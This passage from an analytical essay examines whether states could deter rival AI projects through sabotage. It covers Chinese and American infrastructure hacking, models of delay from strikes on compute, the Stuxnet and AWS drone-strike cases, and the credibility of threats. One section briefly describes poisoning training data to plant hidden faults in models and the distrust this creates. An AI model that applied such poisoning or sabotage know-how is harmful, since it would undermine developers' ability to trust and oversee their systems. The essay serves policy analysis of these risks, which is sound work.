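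Segal and Ferren argue that these attacks don't show the full threat to American infrastructure, and that Washington needs a strategy to counter China's leverage in cyberspace. They are probably right that China could do more than Iran, since it has more hackers and has had longer to prepare. Still, the attacks give some idea of what disruption does when it causes no lasting physical damage. A four-day shutdown of a power station is serious, but it does not set a country's AI project back by months.

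### American access to Chinese systems

The best evidence of American intrusions into China comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Der Spiegel and The New York Times used them to report that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers in an operation that began around 2009. The agency copied emails and some of the source code for Huawei's products. It wanted to know whether the company worked with the Chinese military and how to exploit Huawei equipment in other countries. Snowden also told the South China Morning Post that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing and Chinese phone companies.

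All of this was espionage. Other leaked documents cover sabotage but contain less about China. A 2012 presidential directive published by The Guardian ordered officials to draw up a list of foreign targets for possible cyberattacks. The Washington Post found in leaked budget documents that US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Former officials told the newspaper that the priority targets included China, Iran, Russia and North Korea.

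American strategists have been fairly open about wanting to deter China by threatening its infrastructure. In *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Paul Rosenzweig (2024), a former Homeland Security official, sums up their belief that China wouldn't turn off the lights in New York because America would turn them off in Beijing. He writes that Washington therefore took steps to hold Chinese infrastructure at risk, but doesn't say which systems American hackers got into. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. If the report was right, the United States has probably tried the same in China.

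The operations that officials describe in public are much milder. Brett Leatherman of the FBI has described how his agents spent a weekend fighting a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, for control of a network of hacked devices. The company gave up and destroyed its own infrastructure once it realised it was fighting the FBI. This shows that the FBI can disrupt Chinese hackers, but not whether the United States has penetrated Chinese power stations.

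Beijing has made more serious accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents, and accused the agency of attacking energy, transport, water and communications systems in the province during the Asian Winter Games. In October the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time.

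The ministry said the Americans began stealing data from employees' phones in March 2022 and used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from April 2023. It alleged that between August 2023 and June 2024 they used 42 hacking tools and tried to prepare a way to disrupt the timing system. If true, this would be pre-positioning, because communications, finance and electricity networks all rely on precise time. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the allegations.

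There are reasons to be cautious about the accusation concerning the time centre. As far as outsiders know, the ministry has not let independent investigators examine the machines. The Chinese government also claims that the United States made up Volt Typhoon, which is hard to believe given the findings of Microsoft, Lumen and several allied governments. According to CNAS (2025), Chinese diplomats have reportedly acknowledged that Beijing is infiltrating American infrastructure to gain leverage over the United States because of its support for Taiwan. But the accusation fits what the leaked documents reveal about the NSA's interests and skill, and may well be at least partly true.

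The public record of these intrusions is lopsided. American security companies make money by finding Chinese hackers and publish what they find, often with the government's encouragement. Chinese companies that find American hackers usually publish only what suits Beijing, and American agencies classify their own successes. A tally of known intrusions would make China look far ahead even if the two states had penetrated each other equally. CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* judges that the United States has built a powerful offence but dangerously neglected its defence. Shah, by contrast, thinks China now outpaces the United States in some offensive capabilities, and cites Dutch military intelligence, which considers the two evenly matched.

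### Whether state control makes China harder to penetrate

Anne Neuberger, deputy national security adviser for cyber under Joe Biden, thinks China has a structural advantage in defence. In *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an August 2025 article for Foreign Affairs, she traces it to the Great Firewall, the system China began building in the late 1990s to censor the internet. China can use the technology that scans for forbidden speech to scan for malicious code too. Hackers who attack a Chinese power grid may therefore have to evade the government's monitoring as well as the grid's own defences.

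In the United States, thousands of private companies and local authorities own the infrastructure and protect it as well as they can afford to. The government generally needs their consent to monitor their networks. Washington has required some industries to report attacks after they happen, while Chinese authorities can monitor networks in real time. Neuberger concludes that China can go on the offensive with less fear of retaliation.

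Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, also can't imagine small American utilities managing deterrence by denial within a decade. They would have to keep out a military with tens of thousands of people working on getting in, he says in Lostri, Cary and Patja's *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (2024), a Lawfare podcast. Littleton is a good example of such a utility. Cary is more hopeful about military bases, which have money to spend on resilience and are looking into small nuclear reactors so they don't have to depend on the local grid.

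Ferren argues in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that hitting back harder will do little to reduce Beijing's cyber campaigns, and that American defences have been getting worse. Shah agrees that defences are getting worse, and blames cuts to the government's cyber agencies since 2025.

The American half of this argument is well supported, but the Chinese half is much less certain, because Neuberger describes what the Great Firewall could do and gives no evidence of how often it stops American hackers. Monitoring traffic should help against clumsy attacks from abroad, but less against an intruder who uses a stolen password or tampered hardware. A centrally run system may also use the same software in many places, so that one flaw exposes all of them.

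There is much evidence that Chinese cybersecurity is often poor. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, judged in 2021 that China's core cyber defences were weak compared with America's and its plans for protecting critical infrastructure were at an early stage. In 2022 someone offered to sell what they said were police records on a billion Chinese people, which had apparently sat on an unprotected server in Shanghai. In 2025 more than 500 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a company that sells censorship technology similar to the Great Firewall.

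AI developers have made similar mistakes. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It contained chat histories and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it soon after they reported it. This was carelessness by a young company that had grown very fast, but it gives little reason to think that state control protects Chinese AI developers from ordinary errors. It doesn't show that anyone could have stopped DeepSeek's training runs.

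Beijing has accused the NSA of being inside the National Time Service Center for over a year. If that is true, state monitoring failed to keep the NSA out of one of the country's most sensitive institutions. Shah notes that Chinese leaders have recently put more emphasis on "technical resilience", which suggests that they are worried too. China probably monitors its infrastructure better than the United States does, but that may not be enough to stop the NSA.

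### How long a foothold lasts

Attackers lose hidden access over time as defenders find intruders and replace machines. In a hypothetical case where a foothold has a 10% chance of being removed each month, its chance of surviving a year is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If the attacker has five independent footholds, the chance that at least one survives the year is 1 − (1 − 0.28)⁵, or about 0.81.

Footholds are rarely independent, though. An attacker tends to reuse the same tools and methods, so a defender who learns to recognise them can find several footholds in one sweep. In the table, the risk to each foothold stays at 10% a month, but the share of that risk that comes from sweeps removing all five varies.

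| Attacker's position | Chance that at least one foothold survives a year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| One foothold | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Five footholds, removed independently | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Five footholds, with about half the risk from shared sweeps | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Five footholds, with all the risk from shared sweeps | 0.28 | 0.08 |

In the worst case, five footholds are no more secure than one, because a single discovery can expose them all. In their work on Silent Train, Lumen's researchers found one pattern in the traffic and used it to warn hundreds of victims. The 2024 advisory had a similar effect. Counting victims therefore exaggerates how secure China's access is.

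If a foothold had a 10% chance of being discovered each month, it would have only about a one in 560 chance of lasting five years, as some of Volt Typhoon's did. At 1% a month, the chance would be 55%. Either those victims hardly ever looked for intruders, or Volt Typhoon had so many footholds that a few were bound to survive by chance. Both explanations are plausible for small utilities. Under either one, these cases are a poor guide to how long a hacker could stay inside a leading AI developer, although many people doubt that those companies are secure.

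Attackers can also regain access after losing it. If a foothold lasts ten months on average and takes two months to replace, the attacker has access 83% of the time. After Lumen exposed Volt Typhoon's old relay network in December 2023, for example, the hackers in one part of it went quiet for about fifteen days, according to Lumen's *KV-botnet*. The group quickly set up new servers elsewhere after the FBI's operation, but researchers saw no traffic moving across them until September 2024, Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports.

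These networks are only routes to the victims, and an attacker can replace a route more easily than a foothold deep inside a power company. For MAIM, losing access for even a few months could matter, because the saboteur may need it during those months.

### Whether access to the grid gives access to an AI project

China's access to American public infrastructure lets it threaten the American public to some extent. This could deter Washington, but only by punishment, because cutting off a city's water would not stop a training run. To threaten the AI project itself, China needs access to something the project can't run without.

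Electricity is the most obvious point of attack. A one-gigawatt data centre uses far more power than a town like Littleton, so it will usually connect to the high-voltage grid. The companies that run that grid are larger than small local utilities, and federal cybersecurity rules cover more of their equipment. China's success against small utilities is therefore only weak evidence that it could cut power to the largest AI sites. Water is probably a weaker point of attack, because many new AI data centres recirculate their cooling water and could manage for a while without a fresh supply.

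AI developers are also building their own power stations, much as the military wants reactors for its bases. But if the estimate that Benich and colleagues cite is right, most of the growth in data centre demand up to 2030 will still depend on the wider grid. A private power station also has its own control systems. An intruder in the public grid can't reach them, but one who breaks into the contractor that maintains the turbines might, and guards at the site can't prevent that. Private power makes a site safer only if its operator has better security than the utility it replaces, and nobody outside the industry seems to know whether that is the case.

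Attacking the regional grid to stop a data centre could also do too much damage. It would probably cut off homes and hospitals first, while the data centre switched to its batteries and generators. Lonergan and Poznansky think major attacks on infrastructure could backfire by uniting the American public behind a forceful response. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project without starting a war would find access to the data centre's own equipment far more useful.

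Public evidence of such access is scarce. The Energy Department facilities in DiMolfetta's report may be the nearest that Volt Typhoon has come to an AI project, since the department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and has offered land at four of its sites for AI data centres. But his sources didn't say which facilities the hackers had targeted or whether they got in. Silent Train's operators focused on Texas and two other states. Lumen's explanation, that they were after targets connected to the Indo-Pacific, is more likely than an interest in the very large OpenAI site in Texas.

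The best-documented penetration of an American AI project involved an employee. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The theft was espionage, but a saboteur would need the same kind of detailed knowledge of how a data centre works.

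The equivalent American evidence is older but in one way more striking. More than fifteen years ago, the NSA was reading the emails and source code of Huawei, which now makes China's most important AI chips. The NSA has almost certainly lost that particular access. Still, American hackers are publicly known to have been inside a company now at the centre of China's AI project, whereas Volt Typhoon is publicly known to have been mostly in utilities, government bodies and defence contractors. China's means of hurting the American public are better documented, but that is not a good reason to infer that China also has the better means of stopping its rival's AI project.

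## How long sabotage would set back an AI project

Sabotage matters to an AI race only if it changes when a state reaches some level of AI capability. The time a data centre stays shut is a poor measure of this, because its owner might carry on elsewhere. Even if the Gladstone report is right that a cheap attack could shut a data centre for months, the owner might lose only a few weeks. Measuring the delay requires knowing what would have happened without the attack, which nobody can observe. This is why experts still disagree about the delay in the most famous sabotage case, more than fifteen years later.

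### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. According to MIRI, that was only about 11% of the centrifuges Stuxnet could have affected. If Iran had replaced none of them, each year's worth of enrichment would have taken about 13.5 months.

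The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated that Stuxnet had set back Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, though some experts inside and outside the government doubted it. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly wrecking its centrifuges.

Too few machines broke to explain a delay of 18 months, so if the officials were right, most of the delay must have come from how Iran reacted. The same newspaper reported that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and that they came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Iran might also have expanded the plant faster without the attack, so growing capacity doesn't rule out some delay.

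Attacks on electricity have had shorter effects. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The companies restored it within about six hours, largely by sending staff to reconnect substations by hand, but had to run parts of their networks manually for months. A year later, hackers used more advanced malware against a substation near Kyiv and cut off roughly a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. Dragos later concluded that they had probably hoped to cause lasting physical damage and had failed.

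A six-hour outage would last about 0.3% as long as a 90-day training run. The developer would also lose any training done since it last saved the model, and some time restarting the machines. An attacker would have to cause many such outages, or damage equipment that is hard to replace, to delay an AI project noticeably.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. Another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

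The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. This works well when one zone fails, but the strikes knocked out two of the three in the UAE. Several large banks and a ride-hailing company reported disruptions.

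Early estimates of the repair time were far too low. AWS said recovery could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

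The Iranian strikes closed some of Amazon's Middle East data centres for more than six months, and the Bahrain region for longer. But according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most customers had moved before the Bahrain region failed, and others later restored their services from backups. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the initial disruption as localised, whereas some earlier software failures at AWS caused outages around the world.

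The Gulf sites were a small part of Amazon, and the company as a whole barely slowed after the strikes. AWS's annualised revenue reached a record $169 billion in the quarter after the first strikes, and Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. There is also no public sign that anyone was training a leading AI model at the Gulf sites, so the strikes are better evidence about repairing data centres than about delaying AI.

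They may even be a poor guide to repair times, because Amazon has little reason to hurry expensive equipment into a building that Iran might hit again, whereas a government that thought its survival depended on AI might pay to rebuild at once. There is weak evidence of faster repairs in Russia. *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ؛ چالش تازه کشورهای حاشیه خلیج فارس*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, describes satellite images of damaged roofs and later repairs at two data centres linked to the Russian technology company Yandex, but repaired roofs don't prove that the servers under them work.

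### Why replacement matters more than the first blow

The same damage can cause a short delay or a long one, and an illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose a state's compute triples every year, so that after *t* years it has 3^*t* times what it has today. An attacker then destroys 90% of it.

If all the planned additions still arrive, the state has 3^*t* − 0.9 after *t* years. It regains its old level when 3^*t* = 1.9, which takes 0.58 years, or about seven months. But if the same damage forces growth to restart from the surviving tenth, the state has only 0.1 × 3^*t* after *t* years, and it takes ln 10 / ln 3 years, or 2.1 years, to regain its old level.

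The difference is larger for a project that needs more compute than the state has now. The delay in the table is how much longer the state takes to get enough compute because of the attack.

| Compute the project needs | Time needed without an attack | Delay if planned additions continue | Delay if growth restarts from the surviving tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | None | 7 months | 2.1 years |
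| 3 times today's | 1 year | 3 months | 2.1 years |
| 9 times today's | 2 years | 1 month | 2.1 years |

When the rival state keeps adding machines, the destroyed ones soon become a small part of what it would have had without the attack. An attack two years before the rival's breakthrough therefore delays it by about a month.

An attacker could force the slower recovery by also destroying 90% of all new compute, so that the state always had a tenth of what it planned. Destroying 99% throughout would double the delay to 4.2 years, but only a tenth as much compute could survive, which is presumably much harder to achieve than destroying the first 90%.

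If chip deliveries stop for two years and then resume at their old pace, further growth in the state's stock of chips is delayed by two years, even if no installed chips are damaged. Long waits for transformers or chipmaking machines push a sabotaged state towards this slower recovery, because it can't keep building as planned.

### A model of strikes on compute

A more detailed quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute leads to broadly the same conclusion. It covers only physical attacks, so its numbers apply to the higher levels of escalation. It doesn't estimate how long a cyberattack would delay an AI project, or how much a state would lose if an attacker killed its researchers.

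The modeller starts with a target amount of "effective compute" that would be enough for superintelligence. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more hardware. For example, if a new method halves the computation needed to train a given model, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The modeller then forecasts how many chips each country will have and how they will be spread across sites, partly from Epoch AI's data, and uses a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how quickly those chips would help researchers find better methods.

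The last step is to remove some of the compute and see how much later the country reaches the target. The attacker can strike installed compute, chip factories, or both, either once or repeatedly.

| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of installed compute, once | Very little delay, because new compute soon outweighs the loss |
| Leading chip factories (TSMC and SMIC) | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the strike comes late |
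| Installed compute and chip factories | A similar peak delay, which holds up better when the strike comes late |
| The same, plus 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

Overall, the modeller estimates that sabotage would delay an AI project by roughly one to five years. The delay was at most three years in every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. By then the defender has installed most of the chips it needs, and AI is helping to improve the software quickly.

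This result is awkward for MAIM because strikes on chip factories work best early, when governments have the least evidence that superintelligence is coming and the weakest case for attacking. The strikes are least effective in the final year, when the danger would be easiest to see. Even then, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, some with several buildings or power connections that it would have to destroy separately.

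The defender can also reduce the delay by giving its surviving compute to one developer. The modeller assumes that a government could hand over 90% of what is left and that the developer would use all of it for research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from the combined strike on installed compute and factories.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer has 20. The developer uses 37% of its units (the modeller's figure) to serve customers and the other 12.6 for research and training. An attacker then destroys 90 of the country's 100 units. If the government gives the developer 9 of the remaining 10, all for research, the developer's research compute falls by only 29%. If the attacker had destroyed only half the country's compute and the government had again given the developer 90% of what remained, the developer would have had 45 units for research,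 more than three times what it had before. A limited strike could therefore speed up the project.

The example understates one source of delay. The surviving chips would be in many places, and wiring them together for one training run would take time. The developer couldn't move them into just any building, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centres usually lack. Once a government has taken everyone else's chips, it also has no such reserve left, so a second attack does more harm than the first.

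Several of the model's assumptions are open to question, including that the defender will pay whatever it takes to keep building. The modeller admits that private investors and insurers would probably hesitate. If they did, the delays would be longer. Evidence from the Gulf partly supports the assumption, at least for a small number of strikes. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

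The delays also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. If this effect is weak, the defender would find it harder to make up for lost chips with better software, and a strike would delay it longer. The range of one to five years is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Slowing a project or stopping it

MAIM is supposed to deter by denial. A two-year delay makes success more expensive, but a state that can expect to succeed eventually still has a reason to try. MIRI thinks the threat of delay is probably too small to deter a rival that hopes to dominate the world.

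*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that sabotage could stop AI for good. Attacks on big data centres can hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without such data centres. If better software tripled each chip's effective compute every year, a developer left with a tenth of its chips would regain its previous effective compute in 2.1 years without buying more. In practice it would take longer, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

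War games provide some evidence for the same conclusion. Abecassis reports that in the exercises he has seen, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects continued more slowly, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of such games depend heavily on what the organisers think sabotage can do.

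A year's delay can still help an attacker that expects to catch up in that time, and governments could use the year to negotiate or to make AI safer. The modeller doubts that time gained through missile strikes would help negotiations or safety work much, because the victim would be angry, frightened and keen to move its project somewhere harder to attack.

The UAE may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM, and is also considering underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to Reuters. These changes would probably make its AI infrastructure more expensive and slightly slower to build. They would also make the next attack less effective, so an attacker can't assume that it could repeat its first success.

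### Saved copies and lost confidence

If a rival covertly sabotages a training run, developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. They also monitor the model's performance closely, so MIRI expects them to notice serious interference well before the run ends, even if they miss it at first.

Suppose a training run takes 90 days, an attacker corrupts it on day 30 and the engineers notice on day 50. They restart from the copy of the model saved on day 30 and lose 20 days, plus the time they spend investigating. If they notice only at the end, they lose 60 days. Neither loss would change the outcome of a race in which one side is six months ahead, unless the attacker could repeat the sabotage many times.

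Malware that damages hardware would be harder to undo, but MIRI doubts it would reach enough machines. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, and operators who saw machines failing could turn off the power before the malware spread to the rest.

Engineers can recover quickly from a saved copy of the model only if they know which copy is good. If they can't tell when the corruption began, they may have to go back much further or start again. Even a good copy doesn't help if the developer then trains it on the same corrupted data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research which found that the number of corrupted samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so larger training sets may not give developers much protection. But the researchers planted fairly simple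 faults in models much smaller than today's largest, so their results don't show that a state could secretly spoil a leading model.

A state that suspected its model had been corrupted might also stop trusting it, even if it worked. Its generals might refuse to connect the model to military networks, and its developers might not let it write the code for its successor. This delay begins after training has finished, and restoring a saved copy doesn't end it, because the engineers still have to show that the model has no faults, which current methods can't do reliably.

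Iran's reaction to Stuxnet is the best precedent, since shutting down working machines out of suspicion may have delayed its nuclear programme more than the destroyed centrifuges did. An attacker might cause some of the same delay just by spreading a false rumour of sabotage.

Still, a state could not easily rely on such fears for deterrence. The attacker can't predict whether the victim will spend a week or a year checking its model. A government that thinks it is about to lose the race may use a suspect model anyway. Developers can compare a suspect model with one that another team trained separately, and a state with several strong developers has more of these models available. I expect suspicion to delay military use of a model longer than it delays research, where people can check much of the work.

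### Targets other than compute

An AI project can also stall for lack of power, water, data or skilled people. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats each of these, like chips, as something a state can build up at home and damage in a rival. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

The model is a diagram of causes and effects. As an AI project grows, it runs short of a resource, which prompts the state to invest in more of it. New supply arrives after a delay that differs by resource, and growth stalls if the supply arrives too late. The model is the same for both states, so both can choose at the same time which of the other's resources to attack.

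Clancy and Naugle don't estimate how long any attack would delay a project, and they leave corrupted data and tampered chips for later work. The diagram still shows that the damage depends on which resource is scarcest. Suppose a state has enough chips for 100 units of compute but enough power for only 80. Destroying 20 units' worth of chips would leave its working compute at 80, because those chips were idle, while destroying 20 units' worth of power would cut it to 60.

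A given loss of chips would tend to delay China more than the United States, because China is short of chips. A given loss of power would tend to delay the United States more, because American developers are more often short of electrical equipment.

Clancy and Naugle also mention that a rival could slow a project without damaging anything, by using propaganda to strengthen opposition to new data centres and to the power and water projects they need. Many Americans already oppose new data centres near their homes. Propaganda could delay new sites, but it would not affect those already running.

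### The same blow to the leader and the follower

The United States has far more compute than China. In the strike model, China has about 14% of the world's compute, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as Washington cuts off its access to smuggled and rented chips. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 15, and both triple their compute every year.

| Attack | Time for the leader to regain its old level | Time for the follower to regain its old level |
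|---|---|---|
| Destroys 13.5 units, planned additions continue | 6 weeks | 7 months |
| Destroys 90%, planned additions continue | 7 months | 7 months |
| Destroys 90%, growth restarts from what survives | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

An attack that destroys 13.5 units hurts the follower much more than the leader, because that is nearly all the follower has. To destroy the same share of the leader's units, the follower has to destroy 90, which probably means hitting many more sites.

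In this example, the follower's compute is 1.7 years behind the leader's. A strike on the leader would let the follower reach the compute needed for a breakthrough first only if it delayed the leader by more than that. A seven-month delay would not be enough, but a 2.1-year delay would put the follower about four months ahead. In reality, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, because ideas and software spread more easily than chips. A shorter delay might therefore let China catch up in capability, even with much less compute.

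The modeller concludes that an American first strike on Chinese compute would be very difficult and that a Chinese first strike on American compute would be almost infeasible. China would have to destroy more targets, and its armed forces are much less able to fight far from home. Attacking the American supply chain would also cut off Nvidia chips that China uses. If the United States retaliated in proportion, China would end up further behind than it began.

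This seems right about data centres on the American mainland. It is less convincing about Taiwan, where the most valuable chip factories are within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and where a halt in production would reduce America's future compute more than China's. The conclusion also doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which need no ships or bombers, though China would still have to disrupt many separately owned sites at about the same time.

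Recovery would probably be harder for China. If the United States lost 90% of its compute, it could keep buying chips from Taiwan as long as the factories there survived, which puts it closer to the seven-month case. China would have to rebuild with its own limited production and whatever chips it could smuggle, which puts it closer to the 2.1-year case. The United States could therefore delay China's project for longer with the same proportional damage, and would need to hit fewer sites to cause that damage.

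## When a threat of sabotage is believed

A threat deters only if the rival believes it, and a rival may believe a threat that a state lacks the means to carry out. According to the CIA's Duelfer report of 2004, Saddam Hussein encouraged doubt about whether Iraq still had banned weapons, partly to deter Iran. Iraq had no usable stockpile, and the belief that it did contributed to the American invasion.

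If a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, the rival has reason to take the threat seriously only if it accepts these premises:

1. The attacker is able to do serious damage to the project.
2. The attacker will recognise the moment to act before it is too late.
3. The attacker will accept the consequences, including retaliation.

The more a state stands to lose, the less firmly it has to believe a threat of sabotage before it backs down. Suppose a state expects to gain ten times as much from AI dominance as it would lose if someone wrecked its project. It will carry on unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above about 91%. If carrying on instead risked a nuclear war that it considered 1,000 times as bad as losing the project, a 1% chance of war would be enough to stop it.

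These numbers are invented, but they show why doubts that nuclear deterrence can survive may cause MAIM to fail. Even a 91% chance may not be enough, since sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it.

### Proving an ability without losing it

A state can prove that it has a working missile by firing one, without making its other missiles less effective. But if it proves that it is inside a rival's data centre, the rival's engineers will look for the intruder and close the way in. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Erik Gartzke, 2013) similarly argues that the details that would make a cyber threat convincing also help the target defend itself.

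Cyberattacks have a poor record of changing governments' behaviour. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states and found that only about 6% had produced a concession. Many of the operations were spying or harassment, so the figure is weak evidence of what a serious threat could achieve. But Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan also concluded, in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), that cyber power has limited use for coercion by itself, though it can add to other kinds of pressure.

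Some states lose less than others by revealing a capability. Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that a state should be more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would struggle to respond. For example, an attacker with three independent ways into a data centre, each with a 50% chance of working when needed, has an 87.5% chance that at least one will work. If it reveals one and the rival blocks it, the chance falls to 75%, whereas an attacker with only one way in would have none left. If the revelation also prompts a search that cuts the other two to 30% each, the chance falls to 51%.

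A government can also let its rival know that it has access without saying where. The New York Times report about American malware in Russia's grid may have had this effect, whether or not anyone in Washington intended it. The Chinese diplomats' reported acknowledgement that Beijing was infiltrating American infrastructure may have done the same. US agencies have also helped China signal its access by publishing warnings about Volt Typhoon. China lost footholds as a result, but Americans now take its hackers more seriously.

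Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore reply that nobody has to prove a particular weapon works. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to prepare such attacks, and a government that knows this will expect some of them to succeed. This is a good reply to the claim that secret capabilities can't deter at all. But a general reputation for hacking supports only the belief that a rival could probably do harm. A state with a great deal to gain would need near-certainty before it gave up, which such a reputation can't easily provide. China's reputation also comes mainly from hacking utilities and phone companies, so Washington would have to guess whether the same hackers could stop a training run.

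AI may make secrecy less important. If Bahrami and colleagues are right that AI will let attackers rebuild their tools faster than defenders adapt, a state could reveal one way into a target's systems and soon find another, so it could demonstrate its ability more than once. No state has publicly done this against a well-defended AI developer.

Supply leverage is much easier to demonstrate than the ability to carry out sabotage. China's 2025 rare-earth controls showed what a longer embargo might do, and China still had its mines and refineries, so it could make the same threat again. Supply leverage weakens as customers find other suppliers, but this usually takes years, whereas a company can patch a software flaw in hours. Judged only on whether a state could carry it out, a threat to stop deliveries is easier to believe than a threat to sabotage a data centre.

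### Knowing when to act

Even an attacker with perfect tools has to know when to use them. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that the United States and China could watch each other's AI projects well enough to know. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that progress may come too quickly for spies to report it and is spread over many companies and sites. He also argues that spying may provoke the rival, because the same methods can steal secrets.

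Arnold thinks China probably has the easier task. American developers have been careless about security, while Chinese ones work closely with a state that can watch its citizens with few restrictions. The United States gains some insight from the open models that Chinese companies publish, but only into work that a company has finished and chosen to release. If Arnold is right, China's threat is more believable than America's on this premise, regardless of which country could do more damage.

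A state that observes its rival poorly can miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. In Arnold's hypothetical example of the second error, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service while Washington thinks China is racing to superintelligence. False alarms may be more common than missed breakthroughs, because most of what a rival does with chips is not a bid for dominance.

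Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to make such a bid, and that an intelligence agency would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. To be 90% sure after an alarm, the agency would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

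Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM already has a usable red line, the intelligence recursion, which is the point when AI systems take over AI research. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But a developer could cross this line gradually. It might let AI systems do a fifth of its research without supervision one year and a third the next, so no single step would seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem".

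In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects thousands of small advances, which would reach some fields years before others. In that case, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else, and no obvious moment to attack.

Arnold fears that AI progress will be too fast to see, and Mazarr fears that it will be too gradual for a clear red line. Only the fast case is simply bad for MAIM. If progress is slow and both states stay close together, neither has much reason to sabotage the other, so the lack of a red line does less harm. Delaney makes the same distinction, arguing that if AI takes off too quickly, China may not notice in time, and if it takes off too slowly, America may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM needs the lead to grow fast enough to frighten the rival but slowly enough for the rival to respond.

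### What ambiguity can do

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. Laws often rely on words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has specified exactly what a pilot would have to do for NATO to shoot, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

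A vague threat can deter, but the examples differ from MAIM in important ways. A court can decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, but no court will rule on whether a training run was a bid for dominance. A pilot can turn back within seconds of a warning and can tell fairly clearly from the ground below which way to go.

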